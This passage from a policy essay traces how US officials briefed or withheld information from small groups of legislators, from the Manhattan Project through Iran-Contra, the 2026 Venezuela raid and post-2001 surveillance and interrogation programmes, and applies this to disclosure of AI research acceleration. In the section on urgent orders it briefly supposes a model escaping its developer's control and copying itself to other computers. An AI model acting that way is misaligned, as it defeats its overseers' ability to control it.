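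Groves recalled the dispute twenty years later in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. Engel had threatened to make a speech in Congress about the waste unless he could see Oak Ridge, and Groves spent most of an afternoon with Stimson working out a reply. Patterson proposed giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and factories, and letting a few discreet members visit. In May 1945, five House members toured Oak Ridge: Engel, Taber, Clarence Cannon, George Mahon and J. Buell Snyder. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, although Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

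The dispute with Engel complicates the usual argument that telling fewer legislators is safer. A speech about an unexplained billion-dollar project could have drawn the attention of foreign embassies in Washington. Officials had told Engel so little that he had reason to threaten such a speech, and they kept him quiet by letting him see more of the project.

### Where the secrets escaped

Soviet intelligence learned about the project well before the Speaker of the House did. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, American agents first discovered Soviet espionage in February 1943, when they realized that Communists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing on information that reached the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. By April 1944, a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from the Metallurgical Laboratory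 in Chicago. The most damaging espionage took place at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, passed on secrets. Counterintelligence agents did not find out until the war was over. The public learned only in the 1990s that another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, had also spied for the Soviet Union.

The executive had given all of these people access, and none of the espionage in the centre's account came through Congress. But the comparison is weak evidence of how trustworthy legislators are, because so few of them knew anything about the project. Investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage in a project of some 130,000 people. If members of Congress had been as likely to spy as those people, the expected number of cases among seven members would have been about 0.005 (7 × 100 ÷ 130,000).

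One of the seven briefed members may also have leaked the secret. Rayburn later told a historian that he had seen one of them talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. If Rayburn remembered the incident correctly, wartime press restraint protected the secret after a member had talked. But a Cleveland newspaper did reveal the project's existence during the war, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood 2014).

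The information each person could leak matters more than these counts. Fuchs knew how the bomb worked. The seven knew that the government was building an enormously powerful bomb and roughly what it would cost, but they knew little about the physics. If they had leaked this, Germany might have sped up its own research, but nobody could have built a bomb from what they knew.

Groves was willing to take security risks when he thought the project needed someone. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite Oppenheimer's past Communist associations and a warning from a counterintelligence officer, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential". Under the project's rules, people received only the information they needed for their work. Legislators had no claim to information by that standard, because their help wasn't needed to build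 a bomb. The rules didn't take into account that legislators needed the information to decide whether the country should build one.

### Whether Congress consented

Members who voted for the 1944 bill legally authorized the spending, but it is much less clear that they consented to the bomb. Consenting to a policy requires knowing roughly what it is, and these members had every reason to think that "expediting production" meant more of the weapons they already knew about. They could not compare the bomb with other uses for $800 million or attach conditions to its use.

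The usual reply is that a legislature can agree to secrecy in general terms. Congress had declared war, and its members knew that armies develop weapons in secret. They could reasonably have wanted officials to proceed in secret and explain their actions later.

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) works out the conditions for such an agreement. He notes that democracy requires citizens to know about policies so they can judge them, but some policies only work if they are secret. He argues that a government may keep a policy secret as long as the decision to allow that kind of secrecy is itself open to public debate. Officials can, for example, disclose the general type of policy beforehand and the particulars afterwards.

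The Manhattan Project met only the second half of that standard. The government announced the bomb in August 1945, and the prospect of having to explain it had some effect on officials before then. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. But Congress had never debated a rule letting officials disguise a weapon in the budget and tell only a few leaders. Rayburn and the other six accepted the arrangement for colleagues who had not authorized them to. Current covert action law comes closer to Thompson's standard because Congress openly voted for the rules that let a President limit a briefing to eight people.

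By Pozen's test of timing, the disclosure also came too late. The public and most of Congress learned of the bomb only after the Army Air Forces had dropped one on Hiroshima. The original reason for building it, fear of a German bomb, no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945. No sitting legislator belonged to the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on how to use the bomb.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar doubts that briefing a few legislators solves the problem. If legislators oversee a secret programme in secret, citizens cannot tell whether they are questioning officials or deferring to them. Sagar puts more weight on leaks by insiders as a check, although he recognizes that leakers answer to nobody and may have their own motives. The 1944 meetings support his doubt, because the leaders heard only from the project's supporters and could not bring experts. His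 objection would apply less to a larger committee that had its own staff, and whose members disagreed with one another and could report publicly on how officials had treated them.

Other philosophers have looked for a test that does not depend on who was present. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies to the maxim, not the action itself, which may allow some actions to be kept secret. The maxim of hiding new weapons from the enemy in wartime would probably pass, but the maxim of disguising spending from legislators so that they won't ask about it probably would not. The War Department was acting on both.

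*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches the question through the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a law binds people because of who made it, whether or not they approve of its contents. On this basis, one could argue that the appropriation was binding even though members of Congress did not know what they were funding. That might settle whether officials could lawfully spend the money, but the members had still made no judgment about the bomb. Thomas seems to have felt this difficulty. In a letter catalogued under June 1944 but apparently written later, he asked Groves for a statement to help answer people who wanted to know how the government could spend so much without Congress knowing.

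### The joint committee of 1946

The May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which the War Department preferred for the peacetime control of atomic energy, would have given a new commission sweeping powers. Groves and Bush testified that the powers were necessary, but many of the project's scientists objected, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Congress instead passed a bill from Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

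The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, a phrase Congress later reused in the law on intelligence. This gave eighteen legislators a legal right to information, whereas during the war officials had chosen what to tell seven. The committee could also hire its own experts.

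Most members of Congress did not know about a secret agreement with Britain when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to share atomic research and not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. The act cut off nearly all exchange of atomic information with foreign governments, including Britain. The joint committee learned of the agreement in 1947, and several members were furious that a foreign government had held a veto over the use of an American weapon. McMahon later said he would have treated Britain differently had he known.

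The committee did not always keep secrets. In November 1949 one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, said on television that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Until then, the debate over the hydrogen bomb had been secret. Johnson revealed the programme's existence and aim but not the design, and the public could argue about the weapon for some weeks before Truman announced in January 1950 that work would continue. Sagar's mixed view of leaks fits this one well, except that Johnson seems to have made it by accident, while arguing for tighter secrecy.

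A potentially worse loss occurred in January 1953, when the physicist John Wheeler mislaid a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on a night train to Washington. The FBI never recovered it. The committee's staff had prepared the document as part of a history of the programme and sent it to Wheeler for comment. A committee that wants to understand a technical subject has to write things down and consult specialists, and each copy increases the risk that the secret will get out.

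Not every story about the committee's subject came from a leak, since reporters can start guessing when they see who arrives at a meeting. In July 1949 Truman met congressional leaders, including senior members of the joint committee, and two weeks later he read reporters a statement to end what he called "so much conjecture", according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1949).

The joint committee used what it knew to demand more weapons, and sooner. McMahon, its chairman from 1949, pressed Truman hard to build the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the commission's scientific advisers. The committee's record gives reason to doubt an assumption sometimes made by supporters of briefing legislators about AI acceleration, that legislators would want to slow it down.

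### Where the comparison with AI fails

Congress had declared war a year before Roosevelt approved the project, so members had already authorized the general aim the bomb was meant to serve. Legislators have taken no comparable vote to authorize the AI companies' race to automate their own research, so the argument that they have consented in general terms is weaker for AI.

The bomb was also a government project. Stimson went to Rayburn because the project needed $800 million, and Engel could press his questions because his subcommittee controlled the money. AI developers raise their own funds, so no agency has to ask Congress for money on their behalf. An agency also knows less about a company's research than Groves did about his own laboratories.

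The atomic bomb had one purpose and one buyer, whereas AI developers sell their models to businesses and the public. A speed-up in AI research therefore affects jobs, competition and the security of ordinary software as well as defence, so legislators have more to decide than whether to pay for a weapon. Officials also had to explain the bomb project once the war ended. AI research has no such end date, so a promise to tell Congress afterwards would mean little unless someone set a deadline.

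## The Iran arms sales of 1986 and the Venezuela raid of 2026

The 1980 law that created the Gang of Eight procedure required a president who had not notified Congress in advance of a covert action to report it "in a timely fashion", but set no specific deadline. Six years later, Ronald Reagan's administration sold weapons to Iran for months without informing Congress, and a government lawyer argued that the delay was lawful. In January 2026, Donald Trump's administration seized Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a night raid without warning congressional leaders. Officials justified the secrecy in both cases by saying that notice would have endangered the operation. This argument is much stronger for a raid that lasted less than five hours than for arms sales that went on for more than a year.

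### The order to tell nobody

Before 1980, presidents had to report covert actions to as many as eight committees. The 1980 law cut this to the two intelligence committees. In the press article *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, Lloyd Cutler, Jimmy Carter's former White House counsel, called the "timely fashion" clause a backup and said it gave a president "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months".

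Reagan signed a finding for the arms sales on 17 January 1986. Its aims, according to AP's *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987), were to bring about a more moderate government in Iran, obtain intelligence and free American hostages in Beirut. Reagan determined that it was "essential to limit prior notice", the 1980 law's wording for telling only the Gang of Eight, but he did not tell them either. He ordered the CIA director not to report the finding to Congress "until I otherwise direct", and set no date for reconsidering the order.

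American weapons had been reaching Iran through Israel since the summer of 1985. The Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* revealed the dealings on 3 November 1986, 290 days after the finding. Keeping the sales secret from eight American legislators did nothing to prevent this leak, which came from a factional dispute in Iran, where the buyers knew about the deals.

The silence also hid officials' use of profits from the sales to fund the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, after Congress had cut off military aid to them. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional Iran-Contra committees, found that the failure to report the support for the Contras broke the notification law, and that the delay in reporting the arms sales "abused whatever flexibility Congress built into the statute". The danger to the hostages was a reason to keep the arms sales secret, but not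 to hide how officials used the profits.

### The constitutional argument for delay

Charles Cooper, an assistant attorney general, defended the delay six weeks after the magazine's report, in the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). He argued that "the executive Power", which the Constitution gives the President, includes everything a sovereign has traditionally been free to do in foreign affairs, except what the Constitution assigns to another branch. He relied above all on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

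Cooper placed secret negotiations and intelligence operations at the centre of this power, and held that a statute infringing on it would be void. To avoid that conflict, he argued, ambiguous statutes should be read in the President's favour. "In a timely fashion" is ambiguous, so he took it to mean as soon as the President judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success.

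Cooper also had practical reasons. A fixed deadline could make it impossible to carry out an operation that needed more time. He quoted John Jay, who wrote in *The Federalist* that some people with useful intelligence would trust the President to keep a secret but not the Senate, let alone a larger assembly. An AI developer deciding whether to volunteer its trade secrets might feel the same way.

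Cooper admitted in a footnote that a silence of several months was open to dispute, and that he had written under time pressure. *Curtiss-Wright* also gives him less support than he claimed. Congress had authorized the President's action in that case, so the Court did not have to decide whether a President could defy a statute. Cooper knew of this objection and replied that the Court's broad view of presidential power had been essential to its decision.

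A larger problem is that Cooper's test doesn't limit how long the President can delay. The President, who wants to keep the secret, also decides when it is safe to reveal it. Cooper would let the President treat several related operations as one and wait until they were all over before telling Congress. If the operations were a series of projects using a developer's unreleased models, Congress might not be told for years.

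Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, had suggested a more useful distinction when Congress was considering the 1980 law. He wanted flexibility for operations that involved grave danger to people or required special speed and secrecy. But he thought officials should generally tell Congress at the outset about activities that would last a long time or have long-term consequences. Cooper answered that the Iran initiative was both long and dangerous, and that Turner had said only "generally". He added that a rule favouring short operations would push presidents towards military action and away from diplomacy.

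These replies are somewhat persuasive for secret diplomacy but not very persuasive for AI acceleration. A speed-up in research may last for months and have consequences for much longer, and telling eight legislators about it would not endanger any hostages. By Turner's standard, officials should report it early.

The constitutional argument is also weaker when the government deals with an American company. Cooper accepted that a President may need legislation to control what Americans do on American soil, even for foreign policy reasons. He cited the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during a labour dispute. Ordering a California developer to stop training a model would look more like the steel case than like secret talks with Iran.

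### What the 1991 reforms left open

The main legal response to the Iran affair was an intelligence act that President George H. W. Bush signed on 14 August 1991. The act contained the first statutory definition of covert action, required findings to be in writing and banned retroactive ones (Conner 1993, *Intelligence Oversight*). It did not specify how many days notice could be delayed.

A Senate bill in 1989 would have required notice of every covert action within 48 hours, but the intelligence committee dropped the requirement in return for a letter from Bush, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, thought a 48-hour rule was unconstitutional and advised a veto, according to the National Security Archive. In 1990 Bush became the first president to veto an intelligence authorization bill, but he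 signed a nearly identical one ten months later.

Congress and President Bush never agreed on what "timely" notice meant. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House and Senate negotiators took it to mean "within a few days". Bush wrote that in the rare cases where he did not give notice beforehand, he expected to give it within a few days, but that he would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay. Robert Gates, his nominee to head the CIA, said he would consider resigning if notice were withheld for more than a few days.

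A president can therefore still claim a right to keep a covert action from Congress for months. The reforms made this harder to defend, because Congress has put its own interpretation on record and the President would have to invoke the Constitution openly when the secret came out. Conner considers the compromise a success, but it depends on presidents choosing to follow Bush's stated intention.

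### Who knew about the Venezuela raid

The raid was short, but preparing for it took months. In a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the force was in place by early December. Trump gave the order at 10:46 pm Eastern time on Friday 2 January. Helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 am and were back over the water with him at 3:29 am, 4 hours and 43 minutes after the order.

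Legislators asked about Venezuela throughout the autumn. In early November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them the United States lacked the legal authority to invade the country and oust Maduro, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026). Hours later, the Senate rejected a measure to block an attack. In mid-December, Senator Mark Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight, said he had received no briefing on the administration's intentions, as Rego (2025) reported in *Gang of Eight member unsure about US goal in Venezuela*.

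Lawyers in the executive branch learned more. Officials briefed the Justice Department on the plan on 22 December, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) describes the department's opinion, dated the next day, which concluded that the operation would not be a war "in the constitutional sense". The administration had this written legal defence ten days before Trump ordered the raid.

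Multiple sources told ABC News that the Gang of Eight received no briefing before the raid began (The Pulse of NH, *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*). One source said the Defense Department notified congressional staff after the raid had started. Rubio said officials called members of Congress "immediately after". Republican leaders also said they had no advance notice, according to Sen. Tim Kaine's office, so party loyalty does not explain the lack of notice. On Monday 5 January, Caine and CIA director John Ratcliffe took part in a classified briefing for a group that The Washington Times (2026) called closer to a "Gang of 16", because the leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs committees also attended.

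### The reasons for silence

Rubio said at a press conference that the raid had depended on conditions that officials checked night after night, and that he could not call legislators to tell them, "Hey, we may do this at some point in the next 15 days." He also described the raid as largely a law enforcement operation to arrest two people under indictment. Trump added that "Congress has a tendency to leak". Byrnes reported in *Cotton defends lack of congressional notification for Maduro operation* that Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the lack of notice was probably one reason the plan had stayed secret during four days of waiting for the right weather.

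Some journalists heard about the raid anyway, and some may well have known more that evening than the Speaker of the House. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that The New York Times and The Washington Post learned of it shortly before it was due to begin and held back their stories to avoid endangering troops. The Times's executive editor, Joe Kahn, disputed part of this in TheWrap's *NY Times Didn't Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin's Request*. He said that his reporters knew of preparations for bolder action but had not verified the details, and that the paper had not withheld a story at the administration's request. However, Mediaite's *'We Thank Them'* reported that Rubio publicly thanked media outlets for holding the story.

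Rubio's point about the weather is a reasonable objection to giving legislators a date that might change every night, but it does not explain why the administration stayed silent after 10:46 pm. By then Trump had given the order, and the helicopters were still more than two hours from the compound. If each call took ten minutes, one official could have reached all eight leaders in 80 minutes. The eight would also have been a small addition to the people who prepared more than 150 aircraft at 20 bases, even if many of those people learned the target late. The administration also seems to have talked to people the raid did not require. In a letter published by Sen. Bennet's office (2026), senators asked why it had consulted oil companies, in Trump's words, "before and after" the operation.

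Calling the raid law enforcement affected which rules applied. The government did not mean to hide its role for long, so the raid was not an obvious case of covert action, and the Gang of Eight statute may not have covered it. PolitiFact reports that legal experts pointed instead to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, under which the President "shall consult with Congress" before certain uses of force. At a Senate hearing on 28 January, Rubio suggested that the resolution's reporting requirement applies when American forces are involved "in a sustained way", according to Just Security's *Five War Powers Takeaways from the Senate's Venezuela Hearing*.

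At the same hearing, Rubio said that the raid had not been "in the realm of possible" until late December, so there had been nothing to notify Congress about. The President may have decided that late, but the planning began earlier. Senators voted in November on whether to block an attack, and knowing then that the military was preparing one would have helped them more than a phone call in January. An agency could make the same argument about AI by saying it will brief Congress once the President is close to a decision. By then, legislators may already have voted on a budget or an AI law without knowing how fast research was moving.

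### Two attacks on Iran

The same administration gave partial notice before American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. White House officials spoke to the Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, but could not reach the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, until afterwards. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, heard about the strikes only afterwards, according to CNN's report on KEYT. NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike* reports that the White House described its contacts with Democratic leaders as "courtesy calls". PolitiFact reports that the administration did tell Republicans. Notifying mainly the President's own party is a much weaker check, because its members have the least reason to object.

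In February 2026, the Gang of Eight had proper notice of the attack that began a war with Iran. Rubio briefed the group for an hour on a Tuesday, then phoned its members on the Friday night before the strikes and reached seven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). The armed services committees heard after the strikes had started, according to OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). After Tuesday's briefing, Schumer publicly urged the administration to "make its case" to the country, but the attack went ahead on Friday night.

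This makes the silence over Venezuela harder to defend, because the two operations were only eight weeks apart and Rubio handled the contacts with Congress in both. A raid on a single compound may be easier to spoil than an air campaign, since even an hour's warning could let the target move. But the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden also depended on finding one man at home, and Scripps News reports that Barack Obama's administration briefed the Gang of Eight on the events leading up to it.

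Being notified did not give the eight much influence over the war. NOTUS reports that Warner said afterwards that Congress had been "totally" irrelevant because it had not used its power. A legislator who gets a phone call on the night of an attack can object but has no time to organize a vote.

### Hours, days and months

The table compares the timescales of these operations with that of AI acceleration.

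| Case | Timescale | Advance notice to the Gang of Eight |
|---|---|---|
| Iran arms sales | 290 days from the finding to the magazine's report | None |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Hours, once the bombers had left | Some members |
| Venezuela raid, January 2026 | About four days of waiting, then less than five hours | None |
| Start of the Iran war, February 2026 | Three to four days from the briefing to the strikes | All eight offered notice, seven reached by phone on the night |
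| AI acceleration at Anthropic | About a year so far, by METR's estimate | No clear duty to give any |

The secrecy around a raid also ends on its own once the raid is over. According to Semafor, Trump was discussing Maduro's capture with The New York Times by 4:30 am, about an hour after the helicopters had left Venezuela, so legislators could start asking questions that morning. The secrecy around the arms sales had no such endpoint, and it could have lasted much longer without the magazine's report. Secrecy about AI acceleration has no natural endpoint either.

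### Orders that cannot wait

Most government decisions about AI acceleration would leave plenty of time to phone the eight members of Congress. Officials would take weeks or months to decide whether to restrict research, buy more computing power or bring a new model into the armed forces. Even a two-day deadline would leave time for a secure meeting with the eight.

If someone is stealing a model, officials could have only minutes to stop it. Suppose the NSA notices someone copying an unreleased model out of a developer's data centre. If the files take up one terabyte and the connection carries ten gigabits per second, the copying takes about 13 minutes (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds). An official who first made ten-minute calls to eight legislators would cut the connection more than an hour too late. It could be just as urgent to halt a model that had escaped its developer's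 control and was copying itself to other computers. In both cases officials should act first and tell legislators afterwards.

The investigation of a theft is a harder case because it could take weeks. Counterintelligence officers might leave the thief's access in place, feed the thief false files and try to identify accomplices. A careless remark by anyone who knew could ruin the operation, so Cooper's argument for waiting is strong here. But the officers could tell the eight that a theft had happened and what the thief had taken, and withhold the suspect's name and the method of detection until the investigation was over. Legislators would need to know that a foreign government might now have the model.

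These emergencies justify delaying news of an order or an investigation, but not keeping the pace of research secret beforehand. Rubio could keep his calls short in February 2026 because he had already briefed the group for an hour that week. Similarly, a legislator who learned in March that a developer's research had tripled in speed could understand a halt order in June from a five-minute call. A legislator who learned of both in the same call would have little choice but to take the official's word for them.

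Congress could revive the 48-hour limit for halt orders and let officials act before giving notice. The main objection to that limit in the 1980s was that some secret operations take longer than two days to succeed. This hardly applies to switching off a model or cutting a connection, because officials would normally know within two days whether it had worked. If it had failed, legislators would have even more reason to know.

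## Surveillance and interrogation programmes disclosed to a few members after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration told a few members of Congress about two secret programmes, the NSA's warrantless interception of communications and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Both ran for years, so the members who knew had far more time to act than the leaders who got a phone call on the night of the 2026 attack on Iran. The programmes are therefore a fairer test of whether limited notification can check misuse. Congress set up the intelligence committees for that purpose after the Church Committee exposed domestic spying in the 1970s.

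### Who knew about the surveillance

Bush first authorized the NSA programme on 4 October 2001. It covered communications into and out of the United States when there was a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special court for such surveillance. The NSA also collected phone and email metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk.

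On 25 October, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the Gang of Four (then Nancy Pelosi, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby). According to the Intelligence Community Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the NSA gave about 49 briefings to members and their staff by January 2007, but only 17 before the press revealed the programme in December 2005. Bush renewed the programme roughly every 45 days, or about 34 times in those four years, which is about twice the number of briefings in that period.

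The Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which changed FISA, on the same day as the first briefing. Almost none of the senators who voted on it knew that the administration was already bypassing FISA. A year later, Hayden told a public hearing of both intelligence committees that the country had to decide where to draw the line between security and liberty. Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, point out that 13 of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 House members on those committees had never heard of the programme. Adler and colleagues worked for Jay Rockefeller, one of the 13, and their account favours him, but the votes and dates are easy to check.

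The committees spent four years reviewing and amending a surveillance law on a false assumption about what the government was doing. This is probably the episode's closest parallel to AI acceleration. Legislators would make a similar mistake if they wrote an AI law believing that research was still moving at last year's pace when it had sped up.

### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller became the Senate committee's vice chairman, its senior Democrat, in January 2003. On 17 July he attended a briefing on the programme with the other three committee leaders. Talking Points Memo reported that he could not discuss it with his staff or with other senators, even those on the committee.

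Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, without staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". According to a book by James Risen, one of the reporters who broke the story, officials had told him he had to write the letter himself. Cheney did not reply. Adler and colleagues found that the Senate committee's leaders had no further briefing on the programme for almost eight months.

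Rockefeller released his copy of the letter after the programme became public, and Republicans asked why he had not done more. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, said that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Cheney later called the letter "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller wrote it to protect himself (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*). Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in the many congressional briefings had ever suggested stopping the programme.

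Hayden's statement may well be accurate, since Rockefeller did not ask Cheney to stop anything in his letter. But Rockefeller wrote plainly that he could not endorse the programme, and he could hardly demand an end to surveillance whose legality he had no means of assessing. The administration treated the absence of a clear objection as support, although the conditions it had set made one hard to formulate.

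### The meeting of March 2004

The most effective challenge to the programme came from inside the executive. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who was allowed to know about it, and even his immediate superior did not know he was working on it. Yoo concluded that FISA did not apply to wartime operations. His successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, noticed that he had left out a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. They also found that Yoo's memoranda inaccurately described some of what the NSA was doing.

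In March 2004, James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme unless the White House changed it. On the afternoon of 10 March, the day before the existing authorization was due to expire, Cheney and other officials called the Gang of Eight to the White House for an emergency meeting about the impasse. They did not invite anyone from the Justice Department, so the leaders could not hear the objections from the lawyers who had raised them.

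Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said that the leaders' consensus was to continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, later denied this, and Pelosi said she had made her disagreement clear. The Intelligence Community Inspectors General had Gonzales's handwritten notes but did not interview the congressional leaders, so their report does not settle the matter. Officials still used the meeting to justify continuing. According to Adler and colleagues, a draft report by the NSA's own inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, listed the members' support among Hayden's reasons for carrying on.

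That evening, Gonzales and the President's chief of staff visited the attorney general, John Ashcroft, in intensive care but failed to get his signature. Bush renewed the programme the next morning without the Justice Department's approval. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, wrote that he was withdrawing the Bureau from the programme. On 17 March, Bush agreed to modify some activities and end others.

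Comey's objection changed the programme within about a week, while Rockefeller's had changed nothing in eight months. Comey had read the legal memoranda and could discuss them with other lawyers. The White House also wanted his signature, and his resignation would have been public. Supporters of executive-only disclosure could reasonably cite this as proof that the executive can check itself, although the check took two and a half years to work and began only after the White House had let more lawyers into the secret. The inspectors general of the Justice Department called the earlier reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate", and concluded that the limits on access had prevented an adequate legal review. Pozen's argument for letting a more varied group into a secret fits this episode well, even though the newcomers were not legislators.

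The NSA's inspector general found no evidence that anyone had intentionally misused the programme. The abuse was therefore that a few senior officials, rather than rogue analysts, had decided to bypass a statute.

### Whether telling so few was lawful

The Congressional Research Service questioned the briefings in a January 2006 memorandum, reasoning that if the NSA programme was intelligence collection rather than covert action, the law appeared to require the administration to inform the full committees. Some members of Congress made the same argument.

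The administration argued, according to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times and that limiting such briefings was common practice. Gonzales also relied on the "due regard" clause. The clause does qualify the duty to report, but it is harder to read as permission to conceal an entire programme for four years. Legislators could have known that the NSA was operating outside FISA, and on what legal theory, without learning whose calls it was intercepting or how.

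The limits on Congress were also stricter than those inside the executive. The Congressional Research Service notes that House and Senate negotiators said in 1991 that they expected the executive to restrict knowledge among its own officials in the same way when it briefed only the Gang of Eight. But Hayden explained the first authorization to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room. Many of them presumably needed to know to do the work, but a few cleared committee lawyers would have added little to that number.

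### What the CIA told the committees

The CIA's programme differed in that the Senate committee knew from the start that Bush had authorized the agency to capture and detain terrorists. He signed the authorization, a covert action document, on 17 September 2001. That autumn, a senior CIA official told the committee that it would hear about every person the agency detained, and that the agency would not engage in torture. The CIA withheld from most members how it later used the authority.

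On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department approved ten coercive techniques for use on the detainee Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) shows that the CIA considered briefing the committee in early August but did not. The agency briefed the leaders of the House committee, Goss and Pelosi, in early September, and the Senate committee's leaders, Graham and Shelby, on 27 September, nearly two months after it began using the techniques.

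Graham asked for more information and wanted staff to visit the detention sites and interview interrogators. CIA officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap" and delayed their next update until after he left the committee in January 2003. They later told Roberts, his successor, that the techniques had produced information that might have saved lives. The study found that the two detainees the officials had cited had not provided intelligence on ongoing plots and had given significant information before the CIA used the techniques on them.

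The restrictions also kept members from learning what their committee already had. In June 2004 the chairman and vice chairman received a critical report by the CIA's inspector general, on condition that they did not share it with other members. Adler and colleagues recount that Senator Carl Levin, who also sat on the committee, kept asking for the legal opinion that had approved the specific techniques, unaware that a copy was attached to that report.

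In 2005, Rockefeller tried to start a committee investigation. In the same month, a CIA official wrote that a detailed briefing was meant to "shut Rockefeller up". Rockefeller asked at the briefing about videotapes of interrogations, and according to his notes, the official in charge did not disclose that any existed. The CIA destroyed the tapes that November, the day after the Senate voted against an independent commission on interrogation.

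The full Senate committee first heard about the techniques on 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. Members other than the leaders learned of the techniques too late to influence how the agency treated most detainees, so by Pozen's test of timing the techniques were a deep secret to them.

### The dispute over Pelosi's briefing

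In May 2009, Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said the CIA had told her at her September 2002 briefing that waterboarding was lawful but was not being used. The agency had used it the month before. According to a CIA list of briefings released that month in 2009, the session covered techniques that interrogators had already used on Abu Zubaydah. Goss, the other member present, also said that he and Pelosi had understood what the CIA was doing.

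The surviving records cannot show who was right. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that a CIA lawyer had deleted a sentence from the draft record of the briefing. According to the deleted sentence, those attending from the House committee had "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". Jose Rodriguez, a senior CIA official, approved the edited version as "short and sweet". The deleted sentence does not name who raised the question, which could have been about techniques already in use or techniques only proposed.

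The CIA's list is not very reliable either. Adler and colleagues note that it names the wrong staff director for one 2004 briefing, and they found no record that a session scheduled for September 2003 took place as planned. Pelosi's account is also weak evidence, because she was recalling events from nearly seven years earlier during a political dispute. If each side had kept a signed summary in 2002, it would have been easier to establish whether the CIA misled her or she knew and stayed silent.

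### The Senate study and the CIA's reply

The Senate's study began after newspapers reported in December 2007 that the tapes had been destroyed. Rockefeller, by then chairman, sent two staff members to read the CIA's cables about the interrogations, and they found far harsher treatment than the agency had described. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues acknowledge in *Minority Views* that the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation in March 2009. Republican members withdrew that September because the attorney general had reopened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. The committee's staff went through more than six million pages of records.

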